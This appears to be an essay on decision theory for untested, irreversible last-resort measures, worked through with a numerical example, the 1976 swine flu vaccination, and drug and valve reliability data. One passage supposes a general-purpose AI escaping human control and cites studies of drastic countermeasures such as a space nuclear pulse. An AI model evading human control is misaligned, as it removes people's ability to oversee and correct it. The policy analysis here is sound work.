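# Deciding on an untested, irreversible last resort under deep uncertainty

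## The decision and a small example

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. This is unusually hard in some emergencies, when milder responses have failed or will take too long and the only remaining remedy is one that nobody has tried at scale. The remedy does serious damage and cannot be undone, and the threat that prompts it may not be real. A government that acts therefore risks doing that damage for nothing, but if it holds back and the threat is real, it may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

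Such a remedy is commonly called a last resort. A last-resort measure ("the measure" or "the remedy" for short) is an action with serious downsides that decision-makers consider only when milder actions have failed or would come too late. A measure can therefore become a last resort while milder options are still untried, because someone believes there is no time for them, and that belief can be wrong.

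### One use, no trial, no way back

Most practical advice about chance relies on repetition. An insurer with ten thousand fire policies cannot predict which houses will burn, but it doesn't need to, because the yearly total is fairly steady. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called this "consolidation", or grouping cases so that their fluctuations tend to cancel. A government that will use a measure at most once has no set of cases to group.

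Probabilities can still be useful for a single case. Someone who must cross a ravine once, by one of two rope bridges, has good reason to pick the kind that breaks less often. Knight thought that in an isolated case it makes no practical difference whether anyone can measure the uncertainty, because people express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials and then treat it like the odds in any other gamble. But he added that an intelligent person seldom regards a decision as wholly isolated, except when it stakes a whole fortune or a life, as a last resort can. The size of the stakes, and how often a person will face similar ones, should then count alongside the mathematical odds. So anyone who decides on a last resort by averaging over the possible outcomes needs a better reason than that results even out in the long run.

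The lack of a trial is a separate difficulty. Unlike a drug with a thousand past patients, an untested remedy has no success rate, so decision-makers have to rely on engineering arguments, partial tests and analogies. For some remedies the first full test is also the first real use, so the result comes too late to inform the decision. Even then, if a government acts and the disaster does not come, observers may be unable to tell whether the remedy worked or there was never a threat.

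"Irreversible" has several meanings. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) pointed out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Somebody who spends an afternoon on tennis instead of work does not get the afternoon back. He found two other meanings more useful. One, from environmental economics, concerns flexibility. When information is missing, it is worth giving something up to keep choices open until more arrives. The other, from environmental ethics, concerns losses that differ in kind from anything that might compensate for them, such as the extinction of a species. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) described irreversibility in terms of repair. Some losses are irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, or because whatever people can do is not enough.

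We can call a last resort irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost about as much as the harm at stake. For someone deciding this week, the loss of a power grid is irreversible if rebuilding it would take engineers ten years at ruinous expense.

Public policy usually treats irreversibility as a reason to act. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Sunstein quotes, says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use scientific doubt as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The irreversibility here belongs to the damage. The precautions are mostly measures such as emission cuts, which a government can relax later if the danger turns out to be small. Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares this kind of precaution to buying an option, paying now for the ability to prevent the harm later.

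A last resort differs from an ordinary precaution because it is irreversible, like the danger it is meant to prevent. Using it gives up the flexibility that a precaution is supposed to preserve. American environmental law addresses this kind of irreversibility by requiring federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Someone who cares about irreversibility therefore has a reason to act and a reason to hold back, and cannot determine which is stronger from irreversibility alone.

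The decision also involves two unknowns, where many textbook decisions have one. The measure does good only if the threat is real and the remedy works. Better detection of the threat does not reduce the doubt about the remedy, and a successful laboratory test of the remedy is no evidence that the threat is real.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The standard vocabulary for degrees of ignorance starts with Knight. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there are no similar instances to study. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty, and it applies to both an unprecedented threat and an untried remedy.

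Deep uncertainty is a wider notion. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, used the term for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces at work relate to one another
- the probabilities to give to the uncertain quantities in that model
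- how to value the possible outcomes

Any one of these is enough to make uncertainty deep. The definition doesn't depend on how much time is available, so it can also cover an emergency. The study dealt with policy over decades, but it presented long-term policy as one example of a larger class of problems. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current overview of the field, lists essentially the same three items.

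The definition goes beyond Knight's by covering more than probabilities. It includes two kinds of disagreement that matter for last resorts. People may disagree about the model, such as whether the threat depends on the thing the measure would destroy. They may also disagree about how to weigh certain damage now against a possible catastrophe later, which data on frequencies could not settle. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, count doubt about the structure of the model and expert disagreement over probabilities among the most important and least tractable kinds of uncertainty. They also note that Yakov Ben-Haim, whose info-gap theory is one method for such cases, calls the same condition "severe uncertainty".

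Under the definition, disagreement is also enough to create deep uncertainty. Suppose one ministry is convinced that the threat is 90 per cent likely to be real, and another that it is 10 per cent likely. Neither has any particular doubt about its estimate or thinks the cabinet faces deep uncertainty, but the cabinet does face it because it has no agreed probability to work with.

Some writers define deep uncertainty more broadly. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, includes incomplete knowledge of which actions are available, now or in the future. This matters here because calling a measure a last resort partly means claiming that no other action is available. If that claim is wrong, even a careful analysis of the measure can lead to the wrong decision.

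Decision-makers under deep uncertainty usually still have a best guess, and often some evidence for it, but they lack a good reason to risk everything on it.

One policy question now under study, how to respond to an AI system that nobody can control, has all of these features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems, and getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". A last resort has a point only if regaining control is possible, and people in the middle of such an event might not know whether it was. The wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI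 Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "no clear path to regaining control", fits their position better. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), at RAND, examined some of the most drastic responses, including a nuclear explosion in space whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. He judged that the effects of such an explosion are probably unknowable without setting one off. He also argued that people would have to be sure the attack would do more harm to the AI's ability to threaten humanity than to humanity's ability to go on fighting it.

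### The example

A small numerical example shows where the methods for such decisions give different answers. Suppose a threat causes a loss of 100 if nobody stops it, measured in lives, money or anything else that adds up. Using the measure adds a loss of 20, whether it works, fails or was never needed because there was no threat. The probability that the threat is real is p, and the best estimate of p is 0.5. If the threat is real, the measure stops it with probability e, its efficacy, and the best estimate of e is 0.6.

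| | Threat real, measure would work | Threat real, measure would fail | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the best estimates | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Loss from holding back | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss from acting | 20 | 120 | 20 |

The probability that the threat is real and the measure would work is p × e = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The probability that the threat is real and the measure would fail is p × (1 − e) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The remaining 0.50 is the probability that there is no threat. The 120 is the full loss from the threat plus the loss caused by the failed measure itself.

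Decision theorists call the part of the table below the probabilities a state-consequence matrix. The rows are actions, the columns are ways the world might be, and each cell holds the consequence of taking that action in that world. The headings are "would work" and "would fail" because, as Helgeson explains, the mathematics of a decision rule can require that the state of the world not depend on the action. Whether a remedy *would* stop the threat is a fact about the world even if nobody ever uses it. Holding back therefore results in a loss of 100 in both of the columns where the threat is real.

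One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every column of the table and better in at least one. We could then choose it without using any probabilities. Neither action dominates here, because acting saves 80 if the threat is real and the measure would work, but wastes 20 in each of the other two columns.

The table is simple enough to be misleading. It has only two rows, so it leaves out waiting for more evidence and using a smaller version of the measure. It also assumes that nothing else would stop a real threat. In practice there are usually ordinary defences, the responses that stay available if nobody uses the measure, and they stop a real threat with some probability d. The table sets d at zero, which leaves no working defences for the measure to cripple. It therefore omits the danger that worried Vermeer, which is that a failed measure could cripple those defences and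 do more harm than the table counts.

Putting both losses on a single scale is also a choice. On Sunstein's second idea of irreversibility, some losses differ in kind. Someone who holds this view may not accept that the destruction the measure causes is one fifth, or any other fraction, of the destruction it might prevent.

The table shows 0.5 whether a panel of experts all say "about even" or the two ministries say 90 and 10 per cent, because both sets of estimates average to 0.5. The methods differ on whether the decision should be the same in both cases.

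The four main approaches need different inputs from the decision-maker. Expected value needs a probability for every column and a number for every loss, and the best option is the one with the smallest probability-weighted total loss. Precaution, at least in its strictest form, needs only a description of the worst that could happen under each option. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues proposed, needs a large set of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions, in which analysts look for options that do reasonably well across a wide range. Info-gap theory needs a best estimate and a requirement, such as a largest tolerable loss, and ranks the options by how wrong the estimate could be before each one failed to meet the requirement.

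## Listing the options and deciding whether to wait

These methods can rank only the options they are given, so the first step is to list the options. People tend to present a last resort to decision-makers as a yes-or-no question with a deadline. Sometimes that is accurate, but often the question combines several choices with different deadlines, and separating them reveals options that had been overlooked.

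Besides giving up the measure for good, a decision-maker usually has at least four options:

- act now, at full scale
- wait, gather evidence and decide later
- use a partial version of the measure, or one that people can undo
- prepare the measure so that it could start quickly, without using it

A partial version of the remedy might cover one region instead of a whole country, or last a day instead of a year. It does less damage if there turns out to be no threat, and it may show whether the remedy works. It can also spoil the remedy, because an intelligent opponent who survives a small attack knows what to expect from a large one. Preparing the remedy without using it takes relatively few resources and shortens the delay if evidence of the threat grows stronger, but it also makes the remedy easier to use by mistake.

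People who are short of ideas can borrow from other fields. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, collected more than 110 strategies after noticing that counter-terrorism experts and electrical engineers used similar ones. They include contingency plans, prototypes, layered defences and parts designed to break so that more important parts survive. Gutfraind also recommends a grid with the possible bad events as rows, the available controls as columns, and a mark wherever a control would reduce a risk. If the row for a threat has marks in several columns, it is too early to call any option a last resort against that threat.

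### Irreversibility on both sides

Much of the theory of when to wait comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and Claude Henry's work of the same year examine decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it builds the dam, it cannot get the valley back. The government may expect to learn in the meantime how much the valley is worth, but it can use that knowledge only if it has not yet built. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits treats the whole choice as if it had to be made today, so it overstates the value of building.

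The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Even a government that cares only about the average outcome, and has no dislike of risk, should count it. Waiting has this value only if there is a chance to learn, so a month's delay has none if nobody will know any more next month than today.

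With a last resort, irreversibility is a reason to act soon as well as a reason to wait. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) makes the same point about environmental policy. Sunk costs, which can't be recovered, are a reason to delay, and permanent damage from pollution is a reason to act sooner. The price of a scrubber that a coal plant has to install is one such sunk cost. Pindyck describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning leads to lower initial emissions, as long as the policy has no sunk costs. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

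Pindyck also calculated how much sunk costs alone should raise the threshold for acting. In his model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts at random, so people know its present size but never its future size. Without that uncertainty, a government should adopt the policy once the harm reaches the break-even level, where the benefits equal the cost. With it, the government should wait until the harm reaches that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of the harm. Higher volatility lowers γ and so raises the multiple. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and no trend, the multiple is about 1.4 if volatility is 10 per cent a year and 2 if it is 20 per cent. A multiple of 2 means the benefits would have to be twice the cost before the policy was worth adopting.

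Those multiples don't carry over to an emergency. Pollution builds up slowly, and a government that waits a year too long can still adopt the policy. But a last resort may stop working while people deliberate, because the disease has spread or the opponent has strengthened its position, so waiting can also eliminate options.

The choice is also rarely all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any level of development, not just all or none. A good argument for postponing the full measure may therefore not apply to a small first step.

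### What waiting is worth in the example

In the example from the previous section, never acting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Acting now brings a certain loss of 20, plus a loss of 100 if the threat is real and the measure fails, so its expected loss is 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 40. If those were the only options, the government should act.

Now suppose the government can first find out for certain whether the threat is real, and that nothing gets worse in the meantime. If the threat is real, it uses the measure and faces an expected loss of 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 60, which is less than the 100 it would lose by doing nothing. If there is no threat, it does nothing and loses nothing. The expected loss is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, so the knowledge is worth 40 − 30 = 10. All of the gain comes from avoiding damage of 20 in the half of cases where there is no threat.

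Knowing whether the remedy works would be worth slightly less. If the government learned that the remedy would work, it would use it and lose 20, and if it learned that the remedy would fail, it would hold back and face an expected loss of 50. The overall expected loss would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32, a gain of 8, assuming that the remedy's chance of working doesn't depend on whether the threat is real. If this government has time for only one investigation, it should investigate the threat.

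Delay usually has a price. Let e′ be the efficacy of the measure after the delay. The expected loss from learning first is then

0.5 × [20 + (1 − e′) × 100] = 60 − 50e′

which equals 40, the loss from acting now, when e′ = 0.40. Waiting for the answer still pays as long as efficacy stays above 0.40, so the measure can lose up to a third of its original efficacy. If a real threat also does damage during the delay that nobody can repair, the margin is smaller. With efficacy unchanged at 0.60, the government could tolerate extra damage of up to 20, because it would suffer that damage only half the time.

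| Option | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back for good | 0.5 × 100 | 50 |
| Act now | 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 | 40 |
| Learn first, efficacy stays at 0.60 | 0.5 × (20 + 40) | 30 |
| Learn first, efficacy falls to 0.40 | 0.5 × (20 + 60) | 40 |
| Learn first, efficacy falls to 0.30 | 0.5 × (20 + 70) | 45 |
| Prepare at a cost of 4, then learn, efficacy stays at 0.60 | 4 + 0.5 × (20 + 40) | 34 |

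The last two rows show why the list should include preparation. If efficacy would fall to 0.30 during the delay, waiting unprepared is worse than acting now. But if spending 4 on preparation keeps efficacy at 0.60, preparing and waiting is better than both. It would remain better than acting now as long as preparation cost the government less than 10.

Someone deciding whether to wait needs the net value of waiting, and quoting the value of learning instead can overstate the case for it. Suppose efficacy falls to 0.50 during the wait. A government that waited and learned nothing would have an expected loss of 45, while one that waited and learned the truth about the threat would have an expected loss of 35. Learning is therefore worth 10 if the government waits, but waiting saves only 5 compared with acting now, because the lost efficacy offsets the other 5. Traeger (2014), in *On option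 values in environmental and resource economics*, drew a similar distinction between two quantities called option value. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth if one waits, while the option value that Dixit and Pindyck developed for investment decisions measures the net value of waiting.

Evidence is seldom certain either. Suppose an investigation gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the threat is real. After an alarm the government acts, with an expected loss of 20 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 52. After an all-clear it holds back, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The two results are equally likely, so the average loss is 36, and the investigation is worth 4 instead of 10. It also justifies less delay, because waiting for it no longer lowers the expected loss once efficacy falls to 0.50. An investigation that is right less than two thirds of the time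 is worth nothing here, because the threat would be more than one third likely even after an all-clear. Acting would still have the lower expected loss, so the result could not change the decision.

The value of an investigation also depends on how sure people already are. The ministry that puts the threat at 90 per cent would act now, and by its own figures certain knowledge would save only 2. The other ministry, which puts it at 10 per cent, would hold back and expect the knowledge to save 4. A cabinet that settles on 50 per cent, midway between them, should value the knowledge at 10. Both ministries can therefore see little reason to investigate even when the government as a whole has a strong one.

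### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a pandemic that never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for the next health secretary, reconstructs how the government made that decision.

That January, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in him and three others. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to this type of virus. By March, investigators knew of thirteen sick men, and blood tests suggested that several hundred more recruits had caught the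 virus without falling seriously ill. They had found no person-to-person spread outside the camp.

The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody gave a number aloud. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but got no answer. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but left the connection between the two vague.

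Only production had a real deadline. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's ordinary supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) explained in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if manufacturers slaughtered the roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. David Sencer was the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the programme there. In a memorandum to the health secretary, Sencer treated production and vaccination as a single "go or no go" decision. He listed four options: do nothing, make the vaccine and leave people to get it through the usual channels, run a purely governmental campaign, or run one that included private doctors. He recommended the last. He did not list making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared.

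The estimates of danger grew as they moved up the government. Within days of the committee's meeting, the health secretary wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Some people in the White House wondered about ordering the vaccine first and deciding later how to distribute it, but the health department replied that air travel would spread the disease too fast. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, remembered the reasoning as "So why decide twice?" On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

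The intermediate option came up again in June, when there was still no sign of the virus. Albert Sabin, the developer of the oral polio vaccine, proposed storing the doses and training volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two of an outbreak. Sencer and his colleagues replied that a vaccination campaign would take two or three months and immunity another two weeks to develop, while a pandemic strain could be widespread in less than two months. In terms of the example, they claimed that efficacy would drop below the break-even point during the delay, and Sabin claimed that preparation would keep it above that point.

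Neither side had much evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg found weak assumptions in the CDC's staff study of stockpiling, such as that clinics would close on Sundays even in an emergency. One state health commissioner told them that in six weeks his state could have vaccinated everyone it could reach. A trial run in one city would have given both sides better evidence. By then, though, state officials were saying their plans had gone too far to change.

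Vaccination did not begin until 1 October, largely because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. By 16 December, more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, about twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Sencer and Millar put the total at 45 million. No pandemic came, and the virus turned up outside Fort Dix that autumn in a single patient, in Missouri, whose infection nobody could trace directly to pigs.

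By then doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. Nationwide surveillance then found 1,098 patients who had fallen ill between October and the end of January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated, according to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979). Some of the 532 would have fallen ill anyway. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which works out at 400 to 450 extra cases. A committee of the US National Academies later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link in adults.

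No ordinary trial could have found a risk that small, because several thousand volunteers would be expected to produce well under one extra case. A staged programme might have found it. Doctors at the time estimated that the syndrome struck about 5,000 Americans a year, or roughly three people per million in any six weeks. If the government had vaccinated a million volunteers and then paused, about ten extra cases on top of those three would probably have stood out, provided that someone was counting cases. With no pandemic under way, that could have been enough reason to stop, after about a fortieth of the harm that the full programme caused.

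In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argued that the government should have decided on production and vaccination separately from the outset, because only production had a tight deadline. They thought that before starting, officials should have answered Alexander's question, which they phrased as "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" One way to do this was to set an automatic trigger for starting vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Planners now call an observation used this way a signpost. Sencer objected that officials had in fact reviewed the programme three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg replied that such reviews needed an explicit statement of the original assumptions, and nobody had written one. They concluded that all-out action without manifest danger had been a mistake.

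Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", but argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They said the programme's direct cost of $137 million was tiny beside the possible cost of a pandemic, and that if the virus had spread, its victims would have far outnumbered the cases of paralysis. They also pointed out that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp and the widespread outbreaks in late summer, so a quiet spring was weak evidence of safety.

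Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government and pressed for immediate vaccination, made a similar point about the summer. He recalled in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (Kilbourne, 2006) that epidemic flu viruses often fade in summer and return in winter. Two flu viruses had also been circulating together in the crowded barracks, and he could not rule out that they had exchanged genes and produced something worse. If he was right, waiting until September would have taught the government very little, and an investigation is only useful if it could change the decision. Sabin's partial answer was that the southern hemisphere was approaching the peak of its flu season in June and had no swine flu either.

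The defence is strongest on making the vaccine, which few people opposed. It is weaker on vaccinating everyone before the virus reappeared, because the case for that depended on how fast a prepared country could vaccinate, which nobody had found out. The government waited more than six months anyway because of the insurers, and it had no rule for using what it learned in that time.

Epidemiology aside, officials had a reason to dislike the intermediate option because they could be blamed if a pandemic came while the doses were in storage. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, one of Sencer's colleagues warned him that people would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

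## Estimating whether an untested remedy will work

The calculations so far assumed that the remedy's efficacy is 0.6, but the decision depends heavily on that number. If the probability of the threat is 0.5, acting now has a lower expected loss than holding back only if efficacy is above 0.40. Because the remedy has never been used, decision-makers can estimate its efficacy by looking at how other new remedies have done, listing the assumptions that must hold, testing parts of the remedy, or running a trial during the emergency itself.

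### The record of other new remedies

A base rate is the share of successes among similar past cases. Medicine has the best records of new remedies, because researchers test many of them in randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the new treatment or the established one. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, combined 743 publicly funded trials with nearly 298,000 patients. They used only complete series of trials, so that unpublished failures would count. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. On average, the new treatments improved survival by about 5 per cent and the trials' main outcomes by about 10 per cent.

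Doctors may ethically assign patients by chance only if they are unsure which treatment is better. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that if researchers were 80 per cent sure of the answer, most patients and clinicians would refuse to take part. Trials therefore take place mainly where the odds already look close to even, and the results come out close to even. A last resort has not been selected in this way, so these results do not show that an untested idea has an even chance of working. The review also covers less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials, and most of the trials it covers are in cancer.

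The record of drug approvals looks much worse. A drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II tests for an effect on a particular disease, and Phase III tests the drug in larger groups and against alternatives. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023 as 47, 28 and 55 per cent, and regulators eventually approved 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submitted. Multiplying the rates for the stages a drug has yet to pass gives its chance of approval.

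| Stage the drug is entering | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 14% |
| Phase III | 51% |
| Regulator's review | 92% |

These figures conflict less with the Cochrane review than they seem to. The review consists mostly of Phase III trials, and a drug entering Phase III also has about an even chance of success, because the earlier phases have already removed most of the failures. Success also means different things in the two records. A treatment succeeds in the review if it does slightly better than the old one, whereas a drug succeeds in the approval figures only if it is effective and safe enough for a regulator and its maker still wants to sell it.

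Even the approval rate depends on how people count. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed data on more than 21,000 compounds. They found that 6.9 per cent of development programmes reached approval when they multiplied the success rates of the separate phases, but 13.8 per cent when they traced each programme from beginning to end. The figures differ because some trial records were missing, and tracing allowed for the fact that a drug in Phase III must normally have passed Phase II, even if the database didn't show it. The choice of comparison group matters even more. By the tracing method, 33.4 per cent of vaccines for infectious diseases reached approval but only 3.4 per cent of cancer drugs.

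A remedy that has worked only in a laboratory resembles a drug entering Phase I, so the lower figures are the better starting point. Laboratory success is weak evidence in medicine. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 91 per cent of drug candidates failed in human trials in the 2010s, almost the same share as in the 1960s. Roughly 77 per cent of failures had biological causes, such as poor efficacy or safety, although most of these drugs must have looked good in animals first. Several of the authors belong to organisations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, but the failure rates come from other researchers' publications.

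The estimate can also reasonably be higher than the drug figures, because those count some drugs that companies dropped for commercial or safety reasons. In our example, efficacy should include only the chance that the measure stops the threat, since the table counts the damage from the measure separately, as a loss of 20. A remedy that relies on well-understood physics may also do better than one that relies on human biology. Still, anyone who gives an untried remedy an efficacy of 0.6 is claiming that it is several times better than the usual candidate, and should be able to explain why.

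### Multiplying the assumptions

One way to explain it is to list everything that must go right. Suppose a government plans to stop a wheat disease with a fungicide that has worked only in greenhouses. Four things have to be true:

- A: factories can make enough of it
- B: aircraft can spread it before the spores leave the region
- C: it kills the fungus in open fields
- D: no resistant strain survives

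The probability that all four hold is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

If each of these probabilities is 0.7, the plan's probability of working is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24. So a plan can be more likely to fail than to work even though each step will probably succeed. To reach 0.6 with four equally likely steps, the government would need a probability of 0.88 at each step.

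The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance of passing each. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed four of them by the following March. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. The low forecast in August may have been reasonable. The more likely error was treating a candidate who had already passed four stages as no stronger than before.

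Remedies can have the same problem when one cause affects several steps. Suppose all four steps in the fungicide plan depend on whether the ministry in charge is well run, and there is a 0.7 chance that it is. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 in a well-run ministry and 0.12 in a badly run one. Each step on its own still has about a 0.7 chance of success. But once the first has succeeded, the ministry is probably well run, and the chance that the second succeeds rises to about 0.91. The chance that all four succeed is about 0.7 × 0.95⁴ = 0.57, more than twice the 0.24 you get by multiplying the four separate probabilities.

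Repairs also raise the chance of success. If the government could fix half of the failures at each step, each 0.7 would become 0.85, and their product would be 0.52. A last resort usually leaves less room for repairs than a long campaign, because there may be no time and no second attempt.

Yudkowsky recommends never using this style of reasoning. That seems too strong, because the formula is correct if the probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. But people tend to choose middling numbers, so a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting it into more steps. Supporters of a plan can make the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If a remedy could work in five independent ways, each with a probability of 0.2, the probability that at least one works is 0.67. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption,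 that probability may be little more than 0.2.

The list of assumptions can also be too short, because people leave out the ones they haven't noticed. For these reasons, the product of the probabilities is a rough check on an estimate of efficacy. The list itself is often more useful, because it shows which assumption is weakest and therefore what to test first.

### Testing the parts

When a remedy can't be tested as a whole, engineers can often test its components separately, and staff can practise in drills. A component test shows that a part works alone, but not that it works with the others. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because software from its contractor, Lockheed Martin, used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Drills can reveal delays and confused instructions, but participants usually know they are in a drill, and nobody is trying to stop them.

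Industrial safety engineers have worked out how much a partial test is worth. Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown valves that normally stay open and must close if something goes wrong. Closing one completely to test it would stop production. The strain can also damage the valve, according to *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration*, a study of undersea safety systems. Operators therefore use a partial-stroke test, moving the valve partway and back. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close fully and seal.

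The standard measure of such a device is its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when someone needs it. Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and a full test every T years finds and repairs all of them. Just after a test the chance of a hidden fault is zero, and just before the next one it is about λT. The average is half of that:

PFDavg = λT / 2

If regular tests can find only a fraction C of the faults, the rest stay hidden for a longer period L, until a more thorough test or the end of the device's life. The formula, which appears in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, then has two parts:

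PFDavg = CλT / 2 + (1 − C)λL / 2

In an example from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a valve develops faults at a rate of 0.016 a year. Partial tests can find faults that account for 0.009 of that rate, and the rest, at 0.007 a year, stay hidden until the plant shuts down every four years. With no partial tests, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. A partial test every three months cuts it by more than half, to 0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2, or about 0.015. But even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because that part comes from faults the tests can't find.

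Even a "full" test may miss some faults. *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, points out that the formula for perfect testing assumes that test conditions match those in a real emergency. According to Valve Magazine (2017), a test that confirms only that a valve can close all the way typically finds about 70 per cent of faults. If the HSE valve had such a test every four years and stayed in service for 20 years, its average probability of failure would be about 0.07, more than twice the 0.032 that the perfect-testing formula gives.

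It is harder to estimate whether an untested remedy will work than whether a valve will. Engineers know λ for a valve because they have records from many similar valves. The formula also assumes that the device worked when it was new, but an untested remedy may never have worked. If its design is wrong, the fault is present from the first day, and frequent inspections do not make it less likely.

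### What a run of clean tests proves

Another common rule applies when every test so far has succeeded. Suppose each test independently fails with probability f. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives about 3/n when n is large. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of n successes in a row would have been less than 5 per cent. After 300 successes in a row, the bound is about 1 per cent.

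For a few tests, the exact equation is more accurate than 3/n. One test without a failure leaves an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance of failure, which is almost no information. Six such tests lower the bound to 39 per cent, just enough to support an efficacy of at least 0.6 in the example. Six realistic, full-scale tests would therefore be valuable, but people cannot run them on a remedy that can be used only once.

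The rule covers only the kinds of failure that the tests could have revealed. Moving a shutdown valve part of the way 3,000 times without trouble would put the chance of its sticking below about 0.1 per cent, but it would not test whether the valve seals. If the seal would leak in one emergency out of five, the valve would fail at least 20 per cent of the time. Similarly, 3,000 successful drills would not show how well a remedy works against an opponent who changes tactics if none of the drills included one.

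### Allowing for a flawed argument

When tests can't settle the question, much of the case for a remedy rests on an argument, such as an engineering calculation or a computer model. The calculation may give a high probability of success, but it holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a correction for this. Let X be the event in question and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

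P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

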